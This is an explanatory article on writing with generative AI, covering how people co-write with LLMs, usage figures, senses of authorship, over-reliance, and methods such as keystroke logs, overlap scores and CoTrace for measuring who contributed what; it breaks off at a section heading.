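# Writing with generative AI: who contributes what, over-reliance, and authorship

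## How people write with AI, and what there is to share out

Writing with generative AI means producing a text together with a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system that composes prose in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People use LLMs for emails, school essays, job applications, company reports and novels. Producing a text through exchanges between a person and an LLM is called co-writing. Unlike a spelling checker, an LLM can supply an argument, so a reader of a co-written text often cannot tell which parts the person thought of, which parts the person only accepted from the LLM, and in what sense the person is the text's author.

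Developers train an LLM on an enormous amount of text to assign a probability to each word or word fragment that might come next in a passage. To write, the model picks a likely candidate, adds it to the passage and repeats the step. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and hold a conversation. The model continues from the text it is given, so the user's notes, half-finished sentences and earlier drafts all shape the output, and some of what looks like the AI's text began with the user. A false sentence can be just as probable a continuation as a true one, so fluency is little evidence of accuracy. Current models can search the web and read files before they answer, which makes errors less likely but does not rule them out.

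### Three ways of writing with an LLM

The least conspicuous way to write with AI is through inline suggestions, continuations that the AI offers at the cursor in an email or document. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, call this the most common way AI suggestions enter people's writing. In the editor they used for their study, a suggestion appears when the writer pauses for about two seconds, and the writer can accept, edit or ignore it. The person keeps writing throughout, and the AI contributes a little text at a time.

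A chat assistant beside a document handles larger pieces of text. The writer asks in ordinary language for an outline, a warmer second paragraph or a version half as long, and the model returns a passage. The writer copies it into the document or, in what developers call a canvas, the model edits the shared document directly. *COWRITER* (Amar, Lieber et al., 2026) treats this as the standard arrangement and objects that it often reduces the human author to a rather passive supervisor who tires of having to review long stretches of prose.

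With an agent, the person hands over a task and the LLM works through many steps, such as finding sources, opening files, drafting and revising, before it responds. OpenAI's agent, Codex, began as a tool for programmers, but people also use it to draft documents, according to *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026). An agent can also work with the writer during the task. Amar and colleagues built one that guides the writer from defining a goal to a final review and keeps asking for the writer's own views.

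Chat and agents differ widely in how often the writer steps in, according to a June report on Claude usage by its maker, Anthropic (2026). The median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in the chat product or in Cowork, a related product for office work. In Claude Code, an agent, the median session that produced a blog post contained one human prompt. The requests were similar. Some of the gap may come from the users, since Claude Code attracts programmers used to automating things, and one prompt can be long enough to hold a full set of notes. Still, a writer who goes 13 rounds has 12 chances to change course after seeing some text, while one who sends a single prompt sees nothing until the draft is finished.

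### How many people write this way

More than a billion people use ChatGPT, and writing remains one of its three leading uses, alongside practical guidance and finding information, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) put adoption at around 10% of the world's adults a year earlier, in July 2025. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) shows that writing still came up more often in work messages than in others in September 2026.

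The 2025 study of more than a million ChatGPT conversations remains the usual reference for how much of people's AI use is writing. *Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) cites its main findings that writing made up 24% of all messages and 40% of work-related ones, and that about two thirds of the writing requests concerned existing text. Writing's share of all messages had been about a third a year earlier, but total use grew so much that the amount of writing must have risen.

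The two-thirds figure doesn't show that people mostly wrote their own texts and had the AI tidy them. According to the study's summary, quoted in National Review, "modifying" includes critiquing, summarizing and translating as well as editing, so it can range from fixing a comma to translating a whole letter. Users also may not have written the text they paste in. And the figure is a share of messages, so a request to shorten one sentence counts the same as a request for a new ten-page report.

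Office data show a similar pattern for editing. In *AI in the Enterprise*, Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026) classified 175,274 prompts sent to the chat version of Microsoft's M365 Copilot in one week of February 2026. Almost a quarter asked for edits to a text. In a larger sample from June to September 2025, the broader category of refining content rose from under 22% of prompts to 28.5%, while requests to generate new content held steady. Refinement made up 38% of prompts in real estate and property management, compared with 17% in software and IT.

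The share of people who use AI for writing differs from the share of prompts that involve writing. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied 973 organisations six months after each adopted ChatGPT Enterprise, the version employers buy for staff. More than half of the active users did some documentation or technical writing with it in a given week. In Anthropic's June data, written deliverables such as documents and presentations accounted for about a third of conversations in chat and Cowork. Blog posts and articles were mostly for work (81%), while creative writing was mostly personal. Documents and reports were the most common product of coursework conversations, at 21%.

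All these numbers come from companies' records of their own products, but a survey can cover use across products. In October 2025, Lira and colleagues worked with the polling organisation Gallup to ask a nationally representative sample of 2,637 Americans aged 18 to 28 what they had used AI for in the past month. Writing came second, at 45%, behind using AI in place of Google (64%) and ahead of making images (35%). In the same survey, 79% agreed that AI makes people lazier.

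Inline suggestions are the large gap in this record. The Copilot figures leave out help that appears inside the document, and the ChatGPT and Claude figures cover only what people type to a chatbot or an agent. If Bhat and colleagues are right that inline help is the most common way of writing with AI, the best usage data miss it. Polls may miss it too, because people who accept a grey half-sentence in an email may not think of that as using AI.

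### Ideas, wording and decisions

A count of messages shows that an AI took part in the writing, but describing what it contributed requires an account of what writing involves. Research on co-writing usually borrows the model that the psychologist John R. Hayes and the rhetoric scholar Linda Flower developed around 1980 by asking people to think aloud while composing and then classifying each statement in the transcripts. The model has three main processes: planning, in which the writer generates ideas, organises them and sets goals; translating, in which the writer puts the ideas into language; and reviewing, in which the writer evaluates and revises the text. A fourth component, the monitor, governs when the writer switches between processes.

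Hayes and Flower (1980), in *Writing as Problem Solving*, report that writing is directed at goals, that its processes can interrupt one another rather than run in a fixed order, and that the goals may change as a result of the writing. For example, someone drafting a complaint may discover in the third paragraph that they want an apology, not a refund. Changing goals were plain in Hayes and Flower's data, but their process model captured only the other two features.

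Thinking aloud reveals only what people are conscious of, and writers are mostly unaware of how a sentence forms, so the method also revealed little about translating. Hayes later revised the model in *Modeling and Remodeling Writing*, adding motivation and transcription (the physical production of text) and dropping the monitor, planning and reviewing as separate parts. Bhat and colleagues use a similar but finer list of a proposer of ideas, a translator, a transcriber and an evaluator. The early model is dated as a theory of the mind, but it still works well as a list of the jobs somebody has to do before a text exists, which is what we need in order to ask who did them.

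We can use this model to identify three things that a person and an AI can share out. *Ideas* come from planning and consist of claims, reasons, facts, examples and a possible order for them. *Wording* comes from translating. *Decisions* occur throughout the model and include setting the goal, judging a passage good or bad, choosing between two versions and declaring the text finished. We give one kind of decision its own name, *goal shaping*, which means proposing or changing what the text should achieve or contain, as distinct from carrying that out.

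Suppose a head teacher has to tell parents that a school trip is cancelled. With inline suggestions, she types "I am sorry to tell you that the trip" and accepts the suggested ending, "has been postponed". She writes nearly the whole letter, but the AI has added the idea that the trip will happen later. In a chat, she gives the reason for the cancellation and the refund date and asks for something friendly in 150 words. The model writes nearly all the wording, but she supplies the facts and the purpose and rejects the first version as too cheerful. With an agent that can open the school's files, she asks it to deal with the cancellation. The agent looks up the insurance terms, chooses to include them, and drafts the letter. She reads it once and sends it, so she has contributed only the original goal and the approval.

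In the first of these cases, three accepted words changed what the letter promised, so a word count can be misleading. The case also shows that ideas and wording are not sharply distinct, because "postponed" is both a choice of word and a claim about the future. No method of sorting text will classify every such phrase as only one or the other.

### Three senses of authorship

People who disagree about whether someone "really wrote" a co-written text often mean different things by *author*. In one sense, the author is whoever supplied the content. If a session log or drafts survive, one can in principle calculate each side's share of the content. This share, called the measured contribution, will differ for ideas, wording and decisions.

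A second sense, perceived authorship, is how far writers feel that they are the author and were in control. It doesn't always match what they contributed. Bhat and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had just written a short opinion piece about social media with inline suggestions, and analysed logs from 1,291 such sessions. The suggestions came from a model based on GPT-3, which is old by now, and the researchers had deliberately instructed it to take one side. Topics that the suggestions raised tended to appear in the finished pieces, even when the researchers excluded text that writers had accepted directly. The interviewed writers nonetheless felt in full control, because they could always have edited the result. Being able to reject ideas did give them real control over the text, but it doesn't mean that they came up with those ideas themselves.

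The feeling of ownership also depends on how the software behaves. Amar and colleagues had 14 graduate students write one blog post with the researchers' guiding agent and another with an ordinary chat and canvas, both using the same underlying model. The sample was small, but the students reported a stronger sense of ownership over the post they wrote with the guiding agent. They were also more engaged in the work when they used it, so their stronger sense of ownership may have been justified.

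The third sense is accountability, meaning that the author must answer for the text's errors and harms. A person becomes accountable by signing, submitting or publishing the text, and through the rules of the school, journal or court that receives it. In politics, accountability has long been separate from the other two senses. A minister who reads out a speechwriter's text has to answer for it in parliament, even if she contributed hardly a sentence and whether or not she feels that the words are her own. So people are not excused because their measured contribution is low, and feeling strongly that a text is theirs does not show that they did the work.

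### When reliance becomes over-reliance

Over-reliance is accepting AI output that the writer should have rejected, changed or checked. It is a failure of judgment and does not depend on how much of the text the AI wrote. A scholar who writes every sentence of an article herself still over-relies if she takes one invented reference from a chatbot. Someone who lets a model draft a whole invitation to a street party has relied on it heavily but probably done nothing wrong.

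Reliance is justified, on the other hand, when the AI is right and the writer has grounds to expect that, or when an error would hardly matter. A rough calculation covers both conditions. Let *p* be the probability that the output contains an error which a check would catch, *L* the harm the error would do, and *c* the effort of checking. Checking is worth it when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*. For the invitation, *L* is tiny except for errors in the date or the address. For a leaflet on medicine doses, *L* is so large that checking is worth it even when *p* is very small. As models improve, *p* falls but *L* stays the same. It can therefore be reasonable to skip a check with a model from 2026 when skipping it would have been careless with one from 2023.

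Writers seldom know *p*, but an experimenter who has planted the errors does, and can count how often people accept a wrong suggestion. That is a sensible way to measure over-reliance, but it misses anyone who accepts everything without reading and happens to receive correct output. Outside the laboratory, the fairer test is whether the writer had good reason at the time to keep the passage.

What the writer "should" have done also depends on what the writing is for. Handing part of one's mental work to a tool, which psychologists call cognitive offloading, is harmless when only the finished text matters, as with a routine notice. But a student's essay on the causes of the First World War is valuable because the student works out the argument, not because a reader needs the essay. A student who accepts a flawless essay from a model has therefore still accepted something they should have changed,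 though checking the facts would not reveal the problem.

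## Measuring who contributed what

In *Who wrote this?*, Zach, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, describes an article he wrote with Claude. He saved a numbered copy each time the draft changed hands, 26 in all, along with his instructions and the whole conversation. This unusually full record let him count the contributions in two ways. Claude had typed about 72% of the words in the final article, Zach 26% and an outside editor 2%. But when he reviewed the 83 substantive changes between versions, he found that a person had caused 87% of them.

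The two counts give different results for a passage that contrasts two scholars who had sent a regulator opposing letters. The passage is Claude's by words but Zach's by cause, since Claude found the letters and wrote every word only because Zach had named both scholars in an instruction.

### Why the record has to start with the first draft

Nobody could have worked out either figure from the article alone. Zach ran it through two AI-text detectors, programs that judge from the wording whether an AI wrote a text. GPTZero classified it as a likely mix of AI and human writing, and Pangram estimated the AI content at 18%. One article is little evidence of how accurate these detectors are in general. But even a flawless detector would have reported the 72% figure but not who thought of contrasting the two scholars.

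Zou, Ansari and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough*, tried to detect where ideas came from rather than who worded them. They collected 12,660 peer reviews of scientific papers, nearly all from before LLMs were in wide use. Three LLMs then reworded these reviews, expanded a few of the reviewer's criticisms into a full review, or wrote a new review from the paper alone. A detector classified the point in each sentence as coming from the human, the AI or both. Its F1 score, which falls when a detector misses cases or raises false alarms, was about 90%. The score dropped to about 60% after the researchers rewrote the AI's sentences to remove habits of style, because much of the earlier success had come from recognising who worded the sentence.

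Some evidence of who contributed what survived the rewriting. Human reviewers drew on knowledge from outside the paper in 28% of their points, compared with 2.7% for the AI. This difference holds across thousands of sentences but is weak evidence about any single one. It may also fade, because the LLMs in the study had only the paper to work from, while current ones can search the web.

Having the prompt as well as the text does not reliably show how much a person contributed. One recent score measures how much easier a text becomes for an LLM to predict when the LLM is given the person's prompt. If the text carries 100 units of surprise without the prompt and 40 with it, the person's score is 60%. In tests, the score fell in the expected order as people supplied less of an article, and it matched 96% of human judgments about pairs of texts. But Amin, Lu and Yin (2026), in *Likelihood Is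 Not Authorship*, found that the same articles could average 85% human or 15% human, depending on which version of the prompt was on record. The score measures how much a prompt helps a model predict a text, which is different from how much the person contributed.

Amin and colleagues also prove a more general limit. Two writers can have identical transcripts even if one thought up the prompt and the other pasted it from a different chatbot. Any method that uses only the transcript must give both the same score. In the worst case, that score is therefore wrong by at least half of the contribution in question, and a better model can't fix that.

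A useful record therefore starts before any AI text exists, with the writer's own notes and the first prompt. Zach's record is good by normal standards, but it starts after the first rough draft, which Claude wrote from his topic and the angles he wanted explored. His 83 changes, and the 87% figure, therefore leave out the stage that set the article's direction. He and Claude also coded the changes themselves, and they counted each one equally, whether it swapped an example or reframed an argument.

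Software can do some of this record-keeping. *Who Asked for This?* (2026) describes a system that stores each request to the AI with the passage it concerned and the text before and after. The sequence of requests can show that a person wrote a paragraph, had an AI proofread it and then had the AI rewrite it, which a label of "human" or "AI" can't. Asking the writer afterwards is a poor substitute, because people misremember which ideas were their own, especially when the work was split between them and an AI.

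### Typed and inserted characters

The shallowest measure of contribution compares the characters the writer typed with those the software inserted. For co-writing with LLMs, this measure goes back to the 2022 dataset CoAuthor. Its 63 crowd workers wrote 830 stories and 615 essays in an editor where the tab key brought up five suggestions from GPT-3. The editor logged every insertion, cursor movement and suggestion with a timestamp, so anyone can replay the 1,445 sessions. According to Stanford's *What is CoAuthor?*, the writers asked for suggestions about 12 times per session, had an acceptance rate of 72.3% and wrote 72.6% of the text themselves.

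To compute such a share, a program replays the log and labels each character with its origin. If the head teacher accepts the suggestion "has been postponed" and then types "cancelled" over the last word, the program counts "has been" as the AI's text and "cancelled" as hers. The method works equally well whatever the quality of the model. But the 72.6% depends on CoAuthor's set-up, in which suggestions were at most 30 tokens (words or word fragments) long, so it shouldn't be read as the human share of AI-assisted writing in general.

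Researchers can also use logs to track what happens to AI text after it is inserted. Davalos and Zhang (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, replayed the CoAuthor sessions and found that 93% of the characters the AI had inserted survived to the final text. Writers deleted their own characters slightly more often than the AI's (9.6% against 7.2%). They had picked these short suggestions themselves, so they may have done much of their rejecting before anything entered the text, and the high survival rate doesn't necessarily mean they were uncritical. By contrast, only 14% of the code suggestions that programmers accepted survived intact. One possible reason is that bad code fails when somebody runs it, and prose has no equivalent test.

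A character count can greatly overstate a writer's contribution. In a made-up example, a student writes a 300-word essay arguing that her town should close its centre to cars. She types 240 of the words and accepts 60 from the AI, so her share of the text is 80%. But the AI supplied the thesis and two of the three arguments, which she put in her own words, so she contributed only one of the four main points, or 25%. A writer can adopt an AI's ideas in this way without intending to deceive anyone, as the writers whom Bhat and colleagues studied did.

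The count can also err in the AI's favour. If a writer pastes in rough notes and asks the AI to tidy them, the log gives the AI every character that comes back. The peer reviews that Zou and colleagues had LLMs reword indicate how large this error can get. The LLMs had written all of the new wording, but in 82 to 91% of the sentences the point was entirely the human reviewer's. (GPT-4o made that judgment, so the exact percentages depend on one model's reading.)

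Researchers have since used the CoAuthor logs to study authorship calibration, meaning how closely writers' estimates of their own share match the measured one.

### Typing rhythm

The character count fails completely when a writer retypes AI text from another window, because every character is then typed. Timing may still reveal the copying. People composing text tend to pause for one to five seconds to plan, type a clause or so in a quick burst, and go back to make changes, while people copying text type at a steadier pace.

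*Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification* (Condrey, 2026) expresses the difference between composing and copying as a correlation between how difficult the content is and how long the writer pauses before it. The correlation is typically 0.3 to 0.6 in composing and below 0.15 in copying. Condrey estimates that this would separate the two 85 to 95% of the time. The estimate combines other researchers' published statistics, including a composition dataset of ten people, and no experiment has tested it. Condrey works for a company, Writerslogic.

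Experimental results are less favorable. Kundu, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Keystroke Dynamics Against Academic Dishonesty in the Age of LLMs*, recorded the keystrokes of 40 students as they answered opinion and science questions in two sessions, one without help and one with the internet and tools such as ChatGPT. They trained a neural network on this data and on two older datasets in which people had either composed or copied text. The network was 75 to 86% accurate when it was trained and tested under the same conditions, such as with the same keyboard. When the conditions differed, accuracy ranged from 52 to 81%, where guessing would get about 50%. The 52 to 81% range is the relevant one for a teacher with a new class that uses a variety of laptops.

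Davalos and Zhang tried the easier task of spotting people who paste in nearly a whole text and then polish it. They had no real examples, so they simulated 400 sessions in which one to three pasted blocks made up 90 to 98% of the document. A classifier using burst sizes, pauses and deletions found almost all of these and misclassified only one of 1,447 real CoAuthor sessions. It did much worse at telling ordinary co-writing from writing with almost no AI, and someone who patiently retyped the text would get past any test based only on timing.

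A cruder rule flagged any session with a burst of more than 511 characters. It caught 97% of the simulated pasting and wrongly flagged 1.7% of real sessions. At those rates, if 20 of 1,000 students had pasted their essays, the rule would flag about 19 of them and about 17 students who had not.

Students can be flagged for innocent reasons, such as drafting in another program, pasting in a teacher's template or dictating. Zach dictated nearly all his revisions, so a typing test would have had almost nothing from him to analyse. Condrey adds that people writing in a second language, slow typists and people with motor impairments may pause in misleading places. Davalos and Zhang accept a flag as a reason to talk to a student, but not as grounds for a finding of misconduct. They want students to know in advance what the software logs and to see the same timeline as the teacher.

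Even a perfect test of typing rhythm would leave the student with the essay about cars at 80% or above, because she composed the sentences herself and her typing doesn't show that the thesis came from the AI.

### Overlap in wording and in meaning

If the AI's output was saved but no keystroke log was, one can compare the output with the final text. One measure is lexical overlap, the share of word sequences that the two have in common. Suppose the AI writes, "Cities should charge drivers more because traffic slows every bus." This sentence has eight three-word sequences, from "Cities should charge" to "slows every bus". If a student changes "every" to "the", the last two sequences change and the other six stay the same, so the overlap is 6/8, or 0.75.

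Now suppose she writes "Cities should bill drivers more since traffic slows the bus". She has changed three words, but none of the eight sequences survives, so the overlap is zero even though the argument is still entirely the AI's. A measure based on single words would give 0.54, because the two versions share 7 of their 13 distinct words. An overlap figure therefore means little unless one knows how long the sequences were and what the researcher divided by. Overlap is still quick to compute for large numbers of texts, and researchers used it in a 302-person experiment on dividing the steps of writing.

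Semantic similarity is meant to detect paraphrasing. A large or small language model turns each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which runs from −1 to 1. But two people answering the same question will write texts with similar meanings even if they haven't seen each other's work.

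*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) measured how much of the similarity between people's writing and an AI suggestion comes from the shared topic. The researchers had 47 people read a short story by O. Henry and complete two writing tasks, one with an AI suggestion and one without. The suggestion was a complete answer for the task of analyzing a character's decision, and an outline for the task of retelling the final scene. The researchers compared every response with the suggestion for that task, including responses from people who hadn't seen it.

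| Similarity to the suggestion | Full answer: not seen | Full answer: seen | Outline: not seen | Outline: seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 0.104 | 0.128* | 0.082 | 0.087 |
| Words and their grammatical roles | 0.035 | 0.061* | 0.015 | 0.021 |
| Meaning | 0.670 | 0.707 | 0.615 | 0.643 |
| Positive or negative tone | 0.070 | 0.147* | 0.011 | 0.036* |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference between people who had and hadn't seen the suggestion. Seeing the full answer raised three of the four measures, while seeing the outline raised only similarity in tone. Similarity of meaning didn't rise reliably for either. People who had never seen the full answer already scored 0.670 against it, so a score of 0.7 for a single essay without a baseline would be almost no evidence of AI influence.

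The outline's lower measured influence could be due to the task. Welzel and Vincent point out that the full answer always went with the analysis and the outline with the retelling. The measures may also have picked up borrowed wording but missed borrowed structure. The outline listed five stages, such as "Recognition" and "Conflict", and a writer could follow all five in a vivid scene that shared hardly a word with it. The participants' own accounts suggest this, since 22 people said they had used the outline and only 15 said they had used the full answer.

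Neither kind of comparison shows whether material came first from the writer or the AI. When a writer supplies notes and the AI turns them into prose, the final text resembles the AI's output partly because that output resembles the notes. A fairer calculation would credit the AI only with what was not already in the writer's own typing, which again requires the saved prompts.

Welzel and Vincent also built an editor that displayed such measures as live bars beside the draft, and watched four university students write in it. One noticed a bar jump after pasting something in. Another tried to push the bars down, and a third decided from the readings that they could rely more on the AI. A study of four people can't show whether the bars improve anyone's writing, but it suggests that writers will treat the numbers as targets. A writer can lower a bar by swapping three words, as in the sentence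 about buses, while keeping the AI's argument.

### Tracing goals with CoTrace

If an AI proposed the thesis of a student's essay, one has to look at their conversation to see that. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) presents CoTrace, a method that looks at such conversations and measures the shaping of goals separately from the work of carrying them out.

In CoTrace a goal consists of an outcome and its requirements. The outcome is what the two sides are making, such as a letter to parents. A requirement is a condition that the letter either meets or fails, such as "gives the date of the refund". LLMs analyse the conversation in four steps:

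1. They split each message into single actions, such as a request, a suggestion or a piece of drafting, and link each action to an outcome. They label each one as shaping, executing or neither.
2. They list the requirements for each outcome and note who created, revised or deleted each one.
3. They identify the actions that influenced each requirement. Influence is *direct* if the action states or changes the requirement, and *indirect* if it supplies something that leads the other side to state it. They also look for later actions that carry the requirement out. Each link gets a score, from 1 to 3 for indirect influence and 4 or 5 for direct.
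4. The scores are added up for each side and each role.

The contribution of speaker *p*, in role *ρ*, to requirement *r* is

*M*(*p*, *ρ*, *r*) = Σ *I*(*a* → *r*),

where *I*(*a* → *r*) is the influence score of action *a*, and the sum runs over all the actions that *p* performed in that role. Adding these results over all the requirements gives the totals for an outcome.

Suppose a chatbot asks the head teacher whether parents will get their money back, and she replies that the letter must promise refunds by 1 June. Her reply creates the requirement and scores 5. If the chatbot's question counts as shaping and as strong indirect influence, it scores 3. Her share of the shaping is then 5/8, or 62.5%, and the chatbot's is 37.5%. The chatbot then writes the sentence about refunds and gets all the credit for execution, which is the only contribution a character log would have recorded.

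#### How reliable the scores are

One of the researchers checked samples from 37 conversations and accepted 97% of the goals, 92% of the requirements and 95% of the influence labels. The check covered only items that CoTrace had extracted, so it didn't measure how many requirements CoTrace missed.

The choice of LLM as judge matters more. Kim and colleagues mainly used GPT-5.2. Its groupings of actions into requirements overlapped by 70% with those of Claude 4.5 Sonnet, but by only 28% with those of Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model. Llama also traced 77% of requirements to the assistant, compared with 37% for GPT-5.2. Agreement was better on the narrower question of influence. When GPT-5.2 and Claude were given the same list of requirements, their scores for the user's influence correlated at 0.84. CoTrace is therefore safer for comparing conversations scored by the same judge than for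 quoting a single percentage as somebody's share.

Most of the errors in the influence labels credited the wrong side. In some cases, the user had stated a broad aim and the model had worked out the specific requirement, but the judge gave the main credit to the user. The researchers added random errors to as many as 30% of the judge's labels, and their main results held. However, this test doesn't address a consistent bias towards the user, which would not cancel out as random errors tend to.

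CoTrace also treats whatever the user types as the user's own. If the student had pasted in a thesis from another chatbot, CoTrace would credit her with it, which is the gap Amin and colleagues describe.

#### What 638 conversations showed

Kim and colleagues applied CoTrace to 638 conversations from a public collection. Of these, 293 were about writing, and the rest were about programming, data analysis and planning. The models did 96 to 99% of the execution but only 11 to 26% of the work of shaping the goals. They rarely set the overall outcome, contributed more to its parts, and contributed most to individual requirements. In academic writing, they supplied about a third of the requirements.

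So the typical user decided what to make, and the chatbot filled in many of the requirements for it. The conversations were with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and other models that are now old, and the shares may well differ for current models.

Indirect influence often came through drafts. The researchers closely examined 30 requirements that users had stated and classed 18 as responses to something the AI had supplied, such as a draft, a plan or background material. Writers' goals shift as they write even without AI, but with an LLM, the writer may not have written the text that prompts the shift.

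Agents appeared to shape goals much less than chatbots, even though they have more freedom to act. In a separate set of logs, agents contributed 5% of the requirements in academic writing and 18% in planning, compared with 33% and 38% for chatbots. This may be partly because CoTrace counts only requirements that somebody states. When the head teacher's agent put the insurance terms in her letter, it decided some of the content, but CoTrace would probably have recorded that as execution. The 5% could therefore seriously underestimate how much agents decide.

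A simulation in which LLMs played both the user and the assistant supports part of this explanation. The assistant contributed 43% of the requirements when it had to send a message before each action, compared with 25% when it did not. The messages gave the assistant more chances to propose things, but they also gave CoTrace more text to analyze. The simulated user's behavior had a larger effect. When that user gave only vague hints, the assistant's share of the requirements rose from 31% to 70%. Real users may behave differently, but somebody who asks for "something on traffic" plausibly leaves the AI more to decide than somebody who lists three arguments.

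More requirements didn't mean better work. Across the simulated sessions, the number of requirements had essentially no correlation with the quality of the result.

#### Showing people the analysis

Ten people planned a day trip with a chatbot and rated their own and the chatbot's contributions from 1 to 5. They rated them again after studying CoTrace's analysis of their conversation, and the rating of their own part in the execution fell by an average of 1.8 points. Nine said the analysis helped them notice something. One agreed with the final plan but said, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions".

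The ratings of goal shaping are harder to interpret. Ratings of the chatbot's part moved by 1.6 points, but in different directions, and on average they fell by 0.4. The changes therefore can't be explained simply by people discovering that the AI had shaped more than they thought. People may also have moved their ratings towards CoTrace's numbers because the numbers were on the screen. One participant objected that CoTrace gave no credit for choosing among the options the chatbot offered, a fair complaint about a method that can only analyse what people type. The task was also planning a trip, and people may have a better or worse sense of what they did when they write an essay.

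The researchers also asked two graduate students to act as teaching assistants and review the chat logs of two students who had each scored 100 on the same assignment. After using CoTrace, the reviewers revised three of their four estimates of how much a student had relied on the AI, but neither changed a grade. One reviewer had given the first student zero because the AI had done the assignment, while the other had left that student's score at 100.

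## Dividing the steps of writing between person and AI

Chat logs show how people divide the work once an AI has answered their first request. In *Prototypical Human-AI Collaboration Behaviors from LLM-Assisted Writing in the Wild*, Mysore, Das and colleagues (2025) analysed about 250,000 writing sessions from Bing Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, and 68,000 from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The models in these sessions were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They used GPT-4o to classify every message after the first.

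People most often followed up by rewording or expanding their request, asking a question about the output, asking for more versions, or changing the text by adding content or altering its style. These follow-ups occurred in 18 to 30% of sessions, while explicit praise, complaints and thanks occurred in 1 to 5%.

Mysore and colleagues also looked for follow-ups that tend to occur together. Seven patterns accounted for 80 to 85% of the variation, but most of them consisted of a single kind of follow-up. People therefore seldom mixed approaches within a session, though they had little chance to with only two follow-ups on average. Rewording the request accounted for the most variation in both collections, perhaps because people are used to rewording search engine queries.

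The follow-up requests depended on the kind of text. Someone selling handmade shoes asked for an email subject line and then for ten more. Another person asked for a document for reviewing an intern's three months at City Hall, and then asked what else could go under areas for improvement. People writing CVs, letters and emails mostly added facts the model couldn't have known. Story writers often built a long text in stages, sometimes just by asking for more.

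In most of these exchanges, the model drafts while the person steers, selects and supplies private facts. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding with CoTrace that people set the direction and models add the detail. Some of the pattern has probably changed since, because people should need to reword their requests less often as models get better at interpreting them. But an applicant still has to tell even a very good model why she left her last job, or give it access to her files.

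Mysore and colleagues kept only sessions with at least one follow-up, so their logs can't be used to count how many people simply take the first draft. The logs also don't record what people did with the text after copying it out of the chat. WildChat isn't typical, either. According to *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), creative writing and editing made up 21.6% of conversations among the least active users in a later version of WildChat, compared with 3.5% among the least active users of Bing Copilot. Some story writers may also edit their original prompt instead of replying to the output. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) starts from that hypothesis and groups near-identical WildChat prompts to recover the series of edits, which a count of follow-ups would miss.

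### Asking for edits and asking for feedback

In *Authorship Drift*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) collected data that chat logs don't include, on how writers felt and what they finally submitted. The 302 participants were native English speakers who had used an LLM in the past month. Each had 30 minutes to write an argumentative essay of at least 300 words on a question from an American school exam, with GPT-4.1 in a chat panel beside the editor. Writers of the best tenth of the essays earned double pay.

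Before sending each new prompt, participants rated their confidence that they could complete the task on their own (self-efficacy) and their trust in the LLM to support them, both on a scale from 1 to 7.

The participants sent 1,410 prompts, or 4.67 each on average. Two of the researchers sorted these by what the writer wanted:

| Request | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Drafting (a whole essay, a section or an outline) | 26.1% |
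| Editing | 21.6% |
| Searching for information | 16.3% |
| Ideas and arguments | 13.1% |
| Reviewing (feedback or an evaluation) | 7.4% |
| Other, such as synonyms or thanks | 15.4% |

People asked the AI to edit their text about three times as often as they asked it to assess the text. The two categories overlap somewhat, since editing also included requests for guidance on improving a draft.

Self-efficacy fell by an average of 0.115 points per turn, while trust in the AI rose by 0.111. Each change adds up to only about half a point over a typical session, but participants varied widely. Self-efficacy stayed roughly stable for 57% of them. It ended at least two points lower for 27.5%, and another 10.9% had a drop of at least two points and then recovered. People with higher trust lost less self-efficacy as the session went on, so trust did not simply replace self-efficacy.

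The participants whose self-efficacy fell used a larger share of their prompts for editing than the stable group. They were also more likely to ask for a draft and then an edit, or for one edit after another. Those who recovered used a larger share for reviewing than those whose self-efficacy fell and stayed down. Park and colleagues suggest that writers still have to decide what to change and how when they get feedback, but let the model decide when they ask for an edit.

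The groups also differed in authorship. Park and colleagues estimated how much each writer took from the AI by removing from its responses whatever the writer had already said, then comparing the rest with the final essay. People whose self-efficacy fell used more of the AI's original material than the stable group did, by both lexical overlap and semantic similarity. The recovery group was in between and did not differ reliably from either. The stable group felt most like the author of the essay, followed by the recovery group and then the group whose self-efficacy fell. The stable group also felt more in control than the other two.

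The overlap score here is the share of the AI's new text that ended up in the essay, not the share of the essay that came from the AI. If the AI produces 1,000 new three-word sequences and 150 of them end up in an essay that has 300 sequences in total, the overlap is 15%, even though half of the essay came from the AI. Someone who asks for many versions and uses one can therefore borrow heavily and still get a low score.

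#### Why this doesn't show that edits cause the loss

The participants chose what to ask the AI for, so the study shows that requests and self-efficacy are associated but doesn't establish which affects the other. Asking for edits may lower a writer's confidence, or a writer who has lost confidence may ask for edits because she doesn't trust herself to make them. Something else may also cause both. A writer who finds with ten minutes left that her argument doesn't work has good reason to doubt that she could finish alone and to ask the AI to fix the text. The groups started with similar self-efficacy, so initial confidence doesn't explain the association, but they may still have differed in skill, effort or interest in the topic.

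The authorship results are even less direct, because Park and colleagues compared authorship between the self-efficacy groups, not between people who asked for edits and people who asked for feedback. Asking for edits was associated with falling self-efficacy, which was associated with weaker authorship, but this doesn't strictly mean that asking for edits was associated with weaker authorship.

Even the overall decline is hard to attribute to the AI. No group wrote without it, and people can lose confidence in an essay without using AI. The main groups also started at about 6 out of 7, so many participants could fall by two points but could not rise by two. The first rating was about academic writing in general, while the later ones were about this essay. Park and colleagues attribute the decline to writers comparing themselves with a model that produced polished text faster than they could.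 If they are right, the decline could be steeper with today's models.

### Giving the person a single role

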